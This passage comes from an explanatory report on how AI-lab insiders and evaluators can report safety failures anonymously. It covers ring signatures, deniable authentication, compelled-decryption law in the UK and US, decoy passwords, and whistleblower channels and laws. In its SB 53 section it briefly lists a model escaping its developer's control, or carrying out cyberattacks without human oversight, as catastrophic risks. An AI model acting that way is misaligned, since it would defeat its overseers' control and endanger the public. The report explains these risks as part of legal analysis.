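2. She picks a random number v.
3. For every other member, she picks a random number xᵢ and runs that member's function forwards to get yᵢ = gᵢ(xᵢ).
4. She works out the only value of her own yₛ for which a chain of encryptions that starts from v also ends at v:

$$E_k(y_r \oplus E_k(y_{r-1} \oplus \cdots E_k(y_1 \oplus v)\cdots)) = v.$$

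5. She uses her private key to run her own function backwards and find the xₛ that gives yₛ.

The ⊕ sign stands for XOR, as in the one-time pad. The signature consists of the public keys, v and all the x values. To check it, the recipient runs every function forwards and confirms that the chain ends where it began. A forger with none of the private keys can also run the functions forwards, but cannot feasibly make the chain end where it began.

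The x values are equally likely to be any set that closes the chain, whoever signs, so they don't reveal which function the signer ran backwards. Even someone with unlimited computing power or the private keys of everyone in the ring could not work out from them who signed. If the lab demands her key, she can hand over the real one. A draft on her laptop could still identify her, and so could a network log, which is why Rivest and colleagues have the cabinet member send his story through an anonymising service.

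### A ring of 500 and a ring of three

Rivest and colleagues' ring signature scheme guarantees that nobody can use the signature to identify the signer with a probability above 1/r, where r is the number of ring members. The table compares a ring of a lab's employees with a ring of visiting evaluators.

| | 500 employees | Three evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| What the recipient learns | An employee signed | Someone on the evaluation team signed |
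| Lab's chance of naming the signer, if all are equally likely | 0.2% | 33% |
| The same chance, if only three members saw the evidence | 33% | 33% |
| Length of the signature, with 2,048-bit RSA keys | About 270 kilobytes | About 2 kilobytes |

The third row follows from what a ring signature leaves unchanged. If pᵢ is the lab's estimate, before it sees the signature, of the chance that person i wrote the report, its estimate afterwards is

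$$P(i\text{ signed}) = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in \text{ring}} p_j}.$$

The signature rules out people outside the ring but does not change the relative suspicion on those inside it. Adding 497 colleagues who could not have known about the safeguard does not protect the signer, because it adds nothing to the fraction's denominator.

A larger ring can also be less persuasive, because one of 500 employees might be a canteen worker who heard a rumour, while one of three evaluators has seen the transcripts. The recipient wants a small ring of well-placed people, but the signer wants a large one. A ring of 40 safety researchers might suit both, provided that all 40 could plausibly have known about the problem. Each member would then have a 2.5% chance of being the signer.

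In the earlier example of a company that dismisses anyone more than 10% likely to have leaked, a ring of ten equally suspect members would be enough to keep each of them at the threshold. Evaluators have a worse problem, because a ring of three hides which of them signed but still identifies their team. The lab can end the whole team's access without finding out who signed, whereas it could hardly dismiss 500 employees over one report.

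A ring signature also proves nothing unless the recipient knows that the public keys belong to the people listed. Rivest and colleagues assume a directory or certificates that link names to keys. If a lab keeps the directory, outsiders may not be able to check it. If the reporter supplies the keys, she could have invented the other 499, or all 500. An evaluation organisation could publish its own staff's keys fairly easily, but the resulting rings would be small, and small rings protect people least.

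### Convincing only the recipient

Anyone who gets hold of a ring signature can check it. A journalist may want that, but it also lets the lab confirm that the report is not a hoax and that someone in the ring wrote it. Naor's *Deniable Ring Authentication* presents an alternative that convinces only the recipient.

In Naor's scheme, the recipient encrypts the same random challenge, tied to the message, under every ring member's public key. Any member can decrypt her copy and answer, so a correct answer shows that a member is present without showing which one. Before the member reveals her answer, the recipient has to prove that everyone's challenge was the same, since otherwise the answer could identify her. The recipient knew the challenge and could have written both sides of the exchange, so the record does not prove that any insider took part, even if a court or an employer seizes it.

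This is easier than giving a coerced recipient a false key, because it hides only whether the message is authentic and leaves its text readable. The scheme needs several messages back and forth over an anonymous network, and the work grows with the size of the ring. Members need only an ordinary encryption key, so an organisation couldn't block the scheme by issuing signature keys in an unusual format, as it could with the 2001 design.

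Rivest and colleagues describe a simpler option, a ring containing only the sender and the recipient. An evaluator could sign a message to a regulator this way. The regulator would know that the evaluator signed it, because the regulator did not, but a third party couldn't tell which of them had. Naor points out that this fails if the recipient has deliberately copied the sender's public key, because both keys in the ring are then the sender's and only she could have signed.

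The better kind of proof depends on what the recipient can do next. A regulator that can demand a lab's records only needs to be convinced itself, because it can then collect evidence that will withstand public scrutiny. A journalist cannot demand records and may need proof to show readers. The experts in Common Dreams want a federal body that could compel documents and testimony after serious AI incidents. Such a body could act on a report without having to prove to others that an insider sent it.

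### What a contract can do

None of these schemes can make a lab hand over missing transcripts, continue an evaluator's access or let her publish. Those depend on enforceable promises. Longpre and colleagues proposed two such promises for outside researchers who test AI models. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would protect researchers from legal action over good-faith testing that follows agreed disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for such work. To prevent misuse of this protection, trusted universities or nonprofits could decide which accounts qualify, or researchers could have a transparent way to appeal suspensions.

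The proposal responds to past incidents. Longpre and colleagues report that companies suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or appeal. They also describe, from their own experience and conversations with colleagues, researchers who chose safer topics or shared findings only with close contacts because they feared the consequences.

The proposal covers models that are already public and leaves out testing before release. An evaluator inside a lab has more to lose, because she cannot just open another account. The same two ideas could still apply to her. The lab would promise not to sue her or end her access because of what she found, and someone outside the lab would decide whether she had broken the rules.

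| What a lab can do to an evaluator | Term or law that could limit it | Where it exists or who proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Sue over good-faith testing | Legal safe harbour | Longpre and colleagues, for released models |
| Cut off access during the work | Independent control of access, or an appeal | Longpre and colleagues, for released models |
| Remove findings without readers knowing | Right to describe the terms and to flag important removals | METR's agreement with OpenAI |
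| Decline to invite anyone next time | A legal duty to have audits | Illinois, from 2028 |

Under METR's agreement with OpenAI, readers know which questions the evaluators could not ask and roughly what kind of material OpenAI removed. But OpenAI had the final say on non-public information, and readers still don't know exactly what it removed. A stronger contract could limit removals to particular categories, such as security details and trade secrets, and let an outside arbitrator settle disputes. The lab would still need some power to remove material, since an evaluator's report could otherwise reveal the design of an unreleased model.

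A contract also does little to protect an evaluator who can't afford to enforce it. METR could probably pay for a lawsuit, since it says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but a university researcher with a small grant probably couldn't. Even METR might hesitate to sue a company whose models it needs to study, which is one reason to put the duty in a law and let a regulator enforce it.

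Safe harbours would not protect every disclosure either. Longpre and colleagues make theirs conditional on following agreed disclosure rules, and an evaluator who gave confidential transcripts to a journalist would probably break them. A contract could partly address this by naming people she may always tell, whatever the agreed scope. The board committee in the White House accord is one candidate, although it belongs to the company under review. A regulator would be more independent, and she could report to it under her own name.

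## Court orders and laws that compel decryption

A contract with a lab does not bind the police or a court, and a state can imprison someone who refuses to decrypt. A state usually has to prove its case before it punishes anyone, which makes it easier to face than an employer in that respect. But giving an investigator a false key can itself be a crime, and British and American law differ on whether a person may refuse to decrypt.

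### Disclosure notices in the United Kingdom

Under Part III of the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000* (RIPA), British authorities can order a person to make encrypted material readable. They must already hold the material lawfully, for example on a seized laptop, and they normally need a judge's permission. They must also have reasonable grounds to believe that the person has the key and that there is no other reasonable way to get the material in readable form. The order must be proportionate and serve a purpose such as national security or the detection of crime.

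Section 53 of the Act makes it a crime to knowingly fail to comply with a notice. The maximum sentence is two years, or five in cases involving national security or child indecency. A government that treated an AI lab's model designs as a national-security matter could seek the longer sentence for someone who refused to decrypt a file about them.

Claiming to have forgotten the password may not help. If prosecutors show that a person had the key earlier, section 53 requires the court to presume that she still has it unless she produces enough evidence to raise a real doubt. If she does, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that she kept it. A researcher who opened the file in March and says in June that she has forgotten the password would need some evidence to support her claim.

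A decoy key does not satisfy a notice either. RIPA lets someone with several keys choose which to surrender, but the chosen key must make the specified material readable, which includes restoring it to its condition before encryption. In the earlier one-time pad example, the key that turns the ciphertext into PASS does not restore FAIL. A researcher who handed it over would have broken the law even if no examiner could prove it. The decoy makes her less likely to be convicted, because for a hidden volume, prosecutors would have to show that the volume exists and that she had its key.

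In *R v S and A* (2008), two men who had received notices argued that disclosing their keys would incriminate them. The Court of Appeal compared an encryption key to the key of a locked drawer, which exists whatever its owner says. The judges accepted that the men's knowledge of their keys could incriminate them if the files were incriminating. They still found the demand proportionate and let the prosecution go ahead, leaving the trial judge free to exclude evidence that would make the trial unfair.

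When the files belong to a company, the notice may never reach the researcher. If her employer also holds the key, RIPA normally requires the authorities to give the notice to a senior officer of the company. The lab would then learn that investigators wanted a particular employee's files, and could decrypt them without asking her.

### Passwords at the British border

Schedule 7 of the Terrorism Act 2000 lets border officers question travellers to find out whether they appear to be involved in terrorism. The officers don't need prior suspicion or a judge's approval, and wilful refusal to cooperate carries up to three months in prison.

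Muhammad Rabbani, a director of the campaign group Cage, refused to give officers at Heathrow the passwords to his phone and laptop in November 2016. He said the devices held confidential material from a man who alleged he had been tortured. A magistrates' court convicted him and gave him a conditional discharge. In *Rabbani v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2018), the High Court upheld the conviction. An evaluator who carried an insider's confidential report through Heathrow could also have to choose between handing over passwords and risking prosecution.

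Parliament created a similar power in 2019 for hostile activity on behalf of another state. It could apply more naturally than a terrorism law to someone officers suspect of carrying an AI lab's secrets abroad.

### The Eleventh Circuit and the TrueCrypt drives

Under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, nobody can be compelled in a criminal case to be a witness against himself. This protection covers testimony, meaning acts that reveal what is in a person's mind, so the police can take a suspect's blood but cannot make him explain why it was found at the scene. Handing over documents can also be testimony, because the suspect thereby admits that the documents exist, that he has them and that they are the ones the government asked for.

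In *Fisher v. United States* (1976), the Supreme Court allowed the government to demand tax papers because their existence and location were "a foregone conclusion". The government already knew where the papers were and could confirm through the accountants that they were genuine, so it learned almost nothing new when they were surrendered. The court refused to apply this foregone-conclusion doctrine in *United States v. Hubbell* (2000), where a man had produced 13,120 pages that prosecutors had not known about.

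The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied both rulings to encryption in *In re Grand Jury Subpoena Duces Tecum Dated March 25, 2011* (Tjoflat, 2012). During a child-abuse-image investigation, police had seized two laptops and five external drives from a man the court called John Doe. The drives had more than five terabytes of space, some of it encrypted with TrueCrypt. A grand jury ordered Doe to produce the decrypted contents. He refused, and a district court jailed him for contempt for nearly eight months before the appeals court ordered his release.

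The government had difficulty because free space on a TrueCrypt drive looks the same as encrypted files. Forensic examiners had found two passwords, but neither revealed anything. The government's witness, Timothy McCrohan, believed the drives held hidden data, but he conceded when Doe questioned him that they might be blank. The judges agreed that the drives could hold perhaps twenty million files, but noted that the government had not shown that they held any.

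Tjoflat concluded that decrypting the drives would be testimony, because Doe would be admitting that he knew of the files, controlled them and could open them. For those admissions to be a foregone conclusion, the government had to show with "reasonable particularity" that it already knew of the files, and it could not show that Doe was able to decrypt anything.

The opinion contrasts Doe with Sebastien Boucher. Border agents searched Boucher's laptop while its encrypted drive was open and saw a file with an incriminating name, and a court later ordered him to decrypt the drive. An AI lab could easily give the government similar knowledge about a researcher's encrypted drive. If the lab's backup log lists a file on that drive named after a failed safety test, the government can say which file it wants.

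TrueCrypt helped Doe even though he never offered anyone a decoy key. He stayed silent, and the uncertainty about what was on the drives hurt the government because it had the burden of proof. An employer's security staff do not have that burden, and the Fifth Amendment does not restrict private companies.

The protection is also limited to answers that could help convict the person who gives them, so the government can remove it by granting immunity. Doe's immunity was too narrow because prosecutors had kept the right to use whatever the drives contained. But a government that mainly wants to identify other leakers could promise not to use the files against the researcher at all, and then compel her to decrypt them. The immunity law that the opinion quotes does not cover perjury, false statements or failure to comply, so prosecutors could still charge her for surrendering a decoy.

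### How state courts divide

Doe's case binds federal courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia. State supreme courts have disagreed about what the Fifth Amendment allows, partly over the difference between ordering a suspect to tell police the password and ordering him to type it in. According to the Federalist Society's *SCOTUS Asked If 5th Amendment Bars Compelling Defendants to Unlock Electronic Devices*, scholars broadly agree that telling police the password is pure testimony, which no court may compel, but they disagree about typing it in.

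| State | Year | What the state supreme court decided |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 2014, 2019 | A court can order a suspect to enter the password if prosecutors prove beyond reasonable doubt that he knows it |
| Pennsylvania | 2019 | A court cannot order a suspect to disclose it |
| Indiana | 2020 | A court could not order the suspect to unlock her phone |
| New Jersey | 2020 | A court can order a suspect to disclose it |
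| Illinois | 2023 | A court can order a suspect to enter it |
| Utah | 2023 | A suspect can refuse to disclose it |

The main dispute is over what the government must already know to compel decryption. If it only has to know that the suspect knows the password, it can usually win, since most people know the passwords to their own phones. If it has to know which files are on the device, as in Doe's case, it will often lose. The second rule would protect a researcher hiding a safety report much better, at least until someone quoted the report in public.

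The US Supreme Court declined to review the New Jersey decision (Law Journal Newsletters, 2021). The defendant in the Illinois case sought review in the *Sneed Cert Petition* (2023), as did Utah in the Utah Attorney General's *UT v. Valdez Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2024). Neither petition appears to have produced a ruling on the question, and as of December 2026 the answer still seems to depend on where the police question someone.

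Two federal appeals courts have also reached conflicting decisions on whether police can make a suspect unlock a phone with a fingerprint or face, according to the Federalist Society's *Do Compelled Biometrics Violate the Fifth Amendment?* Where police can do so, they may not need to ask for a password, in which case the owner has no chance to offer a decoy.

### An order that either password satisfies

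These courts mostly assumed that a device has one password. Cohen, Scheffler and Varia (2022), in *Can the Government Compel Decryption?*, consider a device that also has a duress password, their term for a decoy key. They conclude that a court can order the owner to enter a password but that she may enter the duress one.

A person who obeys an order implies that she can do what it requires and that she has done it. The paper calls these ability and conformity, and argues that *Fisher* permits the order only if the government does not rely on her honesty about either. The government can bring evidence that she knows a password to establish ability, but it needs a way to check what she did to establish conformity.

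Cohen and colleagues therefore build the order around a test, V, which the government proposes and must explain in advance. The government also describes an example action, A*, that would pass V, and presents evidence that the person it wants to compel can perform it. This evidence usually leaves many possibilities open, such as whether the phone has a duress password. V is *demonstrable* if A* passes in every situation consistent with the evidence. If the court grants the order, she may do anything that passes V, not only A*.

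Passing V does not guarantee that the government gets what it wanted. Let T(w) be what the government would have obtained in situation w if she had done exactly what it hoped, and let τ be the record of what it saw when she complied. V *entails* the desired result if some practical procedure P always recovers it, so that

$$P(\tau)=T(w)$$

for every situation w consistent with the evidence and every action that passes V. P may also inspect the device afterwards.

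Suppose the phone contains the message FAIL, and V passes if the phone unlocks and shows any message. The evidence shows that the researcher knows the real password, so V is demonstrable. On an ordinary phone, only that password works, so the government reads FAIL and V entails the result it wanted. On a phone with a duress password, she can also pass V by opening the decoy message, PASS, and the government can't work out FAIL from what it sees. The order is still valid under the model, but it no longer guarantees that the government learns the real message.

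The duress password fails if the government knows of a file that appears only under the real password, because V can then require that file.

| What the government can check | Real password | Duress password |
|---|---|---|
| The phone unlocks and shows a message | Passes | Passes |
| The phone shows a file that only the real password reveals | Passes | Fails |

When an AI-lab insider's employer helps the investigators, the second row is the more likely case. The lab may know the report's file name or have an earlier copy from a backup, and it can give them that evidence before the court writes the order.

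The conclusion rests on strong assumptions. The paper covers only US law and assumes that the government's evidence is true. V must accept the example action every time, and the example cannot require her to say anything. If the government cannot show that she knows any password, it cannot compel meaningful decryption. Cohen and colleagues do not claim that their reading of the law is the correct one, and courts may ignore it.

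A Massachusetts court took the opposite approach in *Commonwealth v. Gelfgatt* (2014), under a protocol stating that the defendant was "expressly ordered not to enter a false or 'fake' password or key". Cohen and colleagues object that the court could not check whether the defendant had complied and so relied on the defendant's honesty, which *Fisher* forbids. They may be right, but anyone who used a decoy despite such an order would risk jail if an appeal court disagreed.

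The 2022 model falls between two other scholarly positions. According to the paper, Orin Kerr thinks duress passwords are unlikely to raise serious Fifth Amendment problems because the government will not notice them, though using one might violate the decryption order. Aloni Cohen and Sunoo Park argued earlier that the government cannot compel decryption unless it can tell the real password from the duress password.

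The device in the model also differs from a TrueCrypt disk because its duress password overwrites the real message with whatever the owner chooses, which the paper describes as unrealistically powerful. A hidden TrueCrypt volume normally leaves the real files in place. This difference could matter in court, because destroying evidence is a separate offence from withholding it.

### Silence, lies and destroyed data

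The Fifth Amendment lets a person stay silent but does not give her a right to lie. The Supreme Court said so in *Brogan v. United States* (1998), where a union officer had falsely answered "no" when federal agents asked whether he had taken money from a company. One federal law sets a penalty of up to five years in prison for knowingly making a materially false statement to federal investigators or concealing a material fact "by any trick, scheme, or device". Another sets a penalty of up to 20 years for concealing or falsifying records to obstruct a federal investigation.

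Nobody seems to have tested whether typing a decoy password falls under these laws. If the order asks only for an unlocked phone, the owner can argue, as Cohen and colleagues do, that either password is honest compliance. That argument gets much weaker if an agent asks whether she has opened everything and she says yes. Deniable encryption usually requires her to say so, since the decoy is useful only if she maintains that there is nothing else.

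The closest American prosecution concerns a password that wiped a phone. Samuel Tunick, the activist from the opening discussion, landed in Atlanta from the Dominican Republic on 24 January 2025. According to The Straits Times' *US man facing charges after allegedly providing a passcode that wiped his phone* (2026), officers repeatedly refused his requests for a lawyer before he gave them a passcode. The screen went blank, flashed, and the phone seemed to restart. He faces up to five years in prison. SC Media's *Man charged for using phone's 'duress' password to wipe data* (2026) calls the case probably the first of its kind in the United States.

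His lawyers argue that the search was unlawful. US courts have generally, though not unanimously, allowed border officers to search devices without a warrant. No court appears to have ruled on the lawyers' arguments by December 2026.

Remillard (2026) raises a different objection in *What everyone is missing about Samuel Tunick and the GrapheneOS duress PIN case*. Prosecutors charged Tunick under a law that forbids destroying property, or taking "any action", to stop the government from taking or keeping control of it. The indictment accuses him of deleting the phone's "digital contents". Remillard argues that the duress PIN in GrapheneOS, the phone's operating system, makes the encrypted data impossible to recover but does not wipe them from the chip. On this view, the officers had as much physical control after he gave them the PIN as before.

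A judge may find this distinction too fine, because data that nobody can ever read are of little use to an investigator. A true decoy key would give the defence a better argument, because it leaves the device and the hidden data intact, and the government could still read the data if it later obtained the real key. Prosecutors could reply that "any action" is broad enough to include a decoy, or they could instead charge the owner with making a false statement.

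The American distinction between silence and lying matters less under British law. Once someone receives a valid RIPA notice, refusing and surrendering a decoy key are both failures to comply. The decoy might prevent a prosecution if the authorities believed it was the real key, but if they discovered it wasn't, they would also have evidence that the person could have complied and chose to deceive them.

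### Going around the reporter

A state often doesn't need to question the insider who sent the report. With public-key encryption, she may have no key that opens her own message, so the recipient is the obvious person to ask. A notice under the UK's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act (RIPA) can go to anyone who holds the key, including a journalist in London.

The recipient may also have weaker grounds for refusing. The American privilege against self-incrimination protects only the person who claims it, and a journalist who committed no crime has nothing of his own to protect. In 2005, the New York Times reporter Judith Miller spent 85 days in jail for refusing to testify about a source. Lawyers have somewhat more protection. In *Fisher*, the lawyers who held the tax papers could not claim the Fifth Amendment for themselves, but the court said that a lawyer who receives papers from a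 client for legal advice can withhold them if the client could have.

A service can reveal only what it keeps. When a grand jury in Virginia demanded records from Signal's developers in 2016, they could provide only the dates an account was created and last connected. A telephone company keeps far more. In 2013, the Justice Department disclosed that it had secretly obtained two months of records for more than 20 Associated Press phone lines while looking for the source of a story. The records listed calls but not what was said, so a decoy for the content would have been useless.

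Location data can reveal a meeting even when no messages were exchanged. Police can use a geofence warrant to ask a company which phones were near a particular place at a particular time. On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that constitutional privacy protections apply to such data even if a user chose to let Google record it (Sherman, 2026, *Supreme Court rules constitutional privacy protections apply to cellphone users location history*). The ruling makes it harder for the government to find out who visited a journalist's office, but it does not stop investigators who have a valid warrant or apply to an employer's own door records.

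An organization's internal records can be enough to identify a source. In 2017, US investigators were looking for the person who had given a classified intelligence report to a news outlet. An audit showed that six people had printed the report and that one of them, Reality Winner, had been in email contact with the outlet from her desk computer. Investigators had thus narrowed the six to one before agents came to her house. An AI lab that logs who opens each evaluation report could give a government a similar list of possible sources.

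### The record on AI-lab staff

No well-known case shows a state forcing an AI-lab employee or outside evaluator to decrypt a safety report. This is weak evidence that it has not happened, because such demands can be secret. A RIPA notice can forbid the recipient to tell anyone about it, with a penalty of up to five years in prison, and American grand juries meet in secret.

Governments already treat what AI staff know as a matter of national interest, although the public examples of state pressure on them do not involve safety reports. In 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to travel to the United States. The FBI searched the home of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, and seized his devices before prosecutors charged him in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets.

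A lab involved in a lawsuit can also use a subpoena to demand private messages. During its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed Nathan Calvin of Encode, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation. Calvin said in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had delivered the subpoena to his home, and that it covered his private messages with former OpenAI employees. OpenAI said it wanted to know who was funding and coordinating its critics. A recipient who answered such a subpoena with a decoy would be deceiving the court as well as the company, and could not later explain the decoy as a refusal to cooperate with an employer.

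## Reporting channels and legal protection for AI workers

An insider who reports through a legally protected channel has less reason to deceive anyone, because the law forbids her employer to punish her for using it. In 2024, AI workers had few such channels. The law offered "scant protection", according to Sayidali and colleagues, and it was press coverage that made OpenAI back down over the exit agreements that put departing staff's equity at risk.

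That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained about broad confidentiality agreements and whistleblower laws that cover only illegal acts, since many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. They asked AI companies for a "verifiably anonymous" process through which staff could take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They accepted that staff should try such a process, once it existed, before going public.

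"Verifiably" means that the reporter, or an auditor she trusts, could check that the people running the channel cannot identify her, rather than having to rely on their promise.

### The channel inside the company

California's law on frontier AI developers, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Under the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1*, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must provide "a reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. It must update the reporter every month and share the reports and its responses with officers and directors every quarter, except with anyone a report accuses.

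SB 53 does not say who should run the internal reporting process or how the anonymity should work. In *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the legal think tank LawAI warns that companies can probably work out who wrote an internal report, and that nothing explicitly bars them from trying. The author is easier to identify if a company opens the channel only to staff with special protection under SB 53. In a lab of 1,000 people where 40 have that protection, each of the 40 would start with a 2.5% chance of being the author instead of 0.1%.

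OpenAI's reporting channel is the Integrity Line, which its Compliance team manages. Staff can report anonymously, in writing or by voice, and the team can write back without learning who they are. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) states that the company has "no way to access the metadata to determine your identity". The policy applies to contractors as well as employees and does not restrict who may use the line for safety concerns, so the pool of people who could have sent a given report starts large.

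The promise about metadata covers only the Integrity Line. If a researcher opens the site on her work laptop, the laptop and the office network may record the visit. The policy mentions no outside audit, so she has to trust the company to keep its promise. The Guardian's messaging tool comes closer to being verifiable, because its developers published the design and outsiders have tested parts of it.

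What she writes may also identify her. Compliance reviews safety concerns with subject-matter experts, who may include the few people able to recognise which test she means and who worked on it. A report of misconduct may go to Security, which OpenAI lists among its typical lead investigators. OpenAI promises in the policy to check for conflicts of interest before anyone takes the case, but that may not reassure a researcher who has heard about a security team inspecting phones.

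The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, reviewed the policy two weeks after its date. AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the 2024 version. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), it counts eight of them as at least partly met, including three of the five it considered critical. AIWI welcomed the central role for Compliance because the legal team's first duty is to the company. But it found no appeals process, no clear independence from executives and no binding language that would let an employee enforce the promise against retaliation.

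AIWI also credits OpenAI with firm deadlines, such as acknowledging a report within two business days and giving an update within 30 days. The policy sets those deadlines for reports of misconduct, but for an anonymous safety concern, OpenAI promises only to follow up and tell the reporter when the review ends. AIWI notes that the policy does not commit OpenAI to the monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires, although OpenAI may provide both in practice.

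People disagree about whether insiders should use internal channels at all. AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues which found that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This figure alone doesn't show that reporting internally is riskier, since 90% of all whistleblowers may start by telling their employer. AIWI's advice to see an independent lawyer first doesn't depend on the figure.

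### What the other companies publish

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of eight developers with a public whistleblowing policy. In their codes of conduct, Google and Meta described ways to raise concerns and promised not to retaliate. Meta's code also mentioned a separate whistleblower policy that outsiders could not find. xAI said its employees could report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. The institute found no public policy at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, though Alibaba's code of ethics referred to internal rules.

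Anthropic had told the institute that it planned to publish more. According to AIWI, by late January 2026 it had released a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's set of safety commitments, though this reporting policy covers fewer subjects than OpenAI's. AIWI still found no published policy from xAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Several companies described their rules privately in the institute's survey, but evaluators and job applicants who have not seen those rules cannot plan around them.

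### Channels outside the company

An insider in California can call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) cites an older rule requiring officials to keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review. SB 53 also exempts these reports from public-records requests. LawAI's statement that the law sets no anonymity or confidentiality requirements for reports to the state therefore seems slightly too pessimistic. But the Attorney General may pass a report on, and the older rule does not clearly cover what happens after the initial review.

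Starting in 2027, the Attorney General must also publish anonymised totals of the reports each year. In January 2026, LawAI counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI. More have probably qualified since, but with so few companies, one of them can infer even from a total that an insider has made a report.

The European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models for the European Commission, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can report anonymously and still answer the office's follow-up questions. The tool's web address, like those of OpenAI's and Meta's reporting lines, includes the name Integrity Line, a product of the German software company EQS. EQS therefore apparently supplies both the regulator and two of the companies that insiders might report to the regulator. This need not be a weakness if EQS cannot read the reports, but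 EQS is another party that might hold connection records and be ordered to produce them.

The nonprofit Psst runs a digital safe that holds a worker's encrypted account until other people come forward about the same problem. Waiting has a price. Suppose four people know about a failed test, one has deposited a report, and each of the others has a 20% chance of doing the same. The chance that at least one joins her is

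$$1-0.8^3\approx 49\%,$$

so about half the time her report would sit in the safe for good.

A match between two reports also protects anonymity less than one might expect. If one of four people reported, each is 25% likely to be a reporter, and a second person's report raises that to 50%. The second report adds corroboration, so a company that dismisses two people who independently described the same failure will find it harder to call either a liar.

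AIWI runs a service called Third Opinion for people who are unsure whether they have anything to report. They help choose independent experts and ask them questions anonymously, without revealing confidential information. This could stop a mistaken report before it does harm. The service works best for general questions, because a precise question about an unreleased model may itself be confidential.

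| Channel | Who runs it | What could still identify the reporter | Who might obtain the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Integrity Line | The employer's Compliance team | Company devices and networks, details in the report | The employer has the report already; courts and regulators can demand it |
| California hotline | The Attorney General | Phone records, follow-up by other agencies | Agencies that receive the referral, and possibly courts |
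| EU AI Office tool | The European Commission | The device, details that reach the company during an inquiry | European courts; an American court would have little hold over it |
| Psst's digital safe | A nonprofit | The device, and the small number of people who knew | A court could order the nonprofit to produce what it holds, subject to any lawyer–client privilege |

A subpoena for company records can also help an insider who reports concerns, because officials who can demand documents from the company do not need to rely on copies she took or quote her. Nolan reports that California's Attorney General served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI on 1 October 2026, in an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving its models.

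### Whom California protects

SB 53 gives its strongest protection to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken a law. Nobody yet knows how many people this covers. LawAI thinks it could be only the part of a safety team that handles catastrophic risk, or it could include anyone who works on information security, since stolen model weights can count as a critical safety incident.

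The danger must also be very large. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight
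- a model escaping the control of its developer or user

An employee who expects a model to cause 40 deaths does not meet the threshold. Neither does one who expects a person to use a model to carry out a devastating cyberattack, because a human is directing it. Safety researchers can rarely tell whether a failed test means 40 deaths, 4,000 or none, so the threshold may deter the people it was written for.

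Reporting a breach of the law is easier, and California protects every employee who does so. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a lab promised to stop a launch if a certain test failed and then launched anyway, any employee could report that to a government agency without estimating casualties. This will be the better route for many safety reports, though its usefulness depends on how much the company promised.

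Contractors and outside evaluators get neither protection. *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, from San Francisco Public Press, reports that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry and that early drafts of the law covered contractors, board members and corporate officers. The Assembly committee lists their removal among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full time for one company might persuade a court to treat her as an employee. A METR researcher who spends six days at a lab could hardly argue that. New York's general whistleblower law already covers contractors and protects reports of dangers that break no law.

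### EU protection since August 2026

The EU has protected people who report breaches of its AI Act since August 2026. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a METR guide for lab staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), explains that employees with contracts under EU law can now enforce the EU's whistleblowing directive against an employer who retaliates. The AI Office had opened its reporting tool about eight months before this protection began. During those months, a person who reported a breach might have had only the tool's confidentiality to protect her.

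The directive reaches further than California's law in several ways. The people it protects include contractors, subcontractors, former employees, job applicants and people who help a reporter, according to a European appendix from OpenAI. An evaluator hired through a lab's European office would probably qualify. The directive also protects people who report anonymously and are later identified by their employer. If a reporter shows that she reported and then suffered harm, her employer has to prove that it acted for another reason.

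Most staff at the large American labs do not work under EU contracts. They can still report to EU authorities, but it is unclear whether California law would protect them. The state's general whistleblower law covers reports to "a government or law enforcement agency" but does not specify whether a foreign agency counts. SB 53 lists the Attorney General and federal authorities as recipients.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI may partly fill this gap. Its signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI but not Meta, promised not to retaliate against "any person" who gives the competent authorities well-founded information about systemic risks from their models. That wording covers contractors, and the code's list of risks includes harmful manipulation, which SB 53 leaves out. But the companies made this commitment to regulators, so a dismissed researcher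 in San Francisco probably could not sue to enforce it.

### The bill in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect current and former AI employees who disclose violations of law or "failures to respond to substantial dangers" (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). They could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own superiors. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, a worker who suffered retaliation could get her job back and twice her lost pay.

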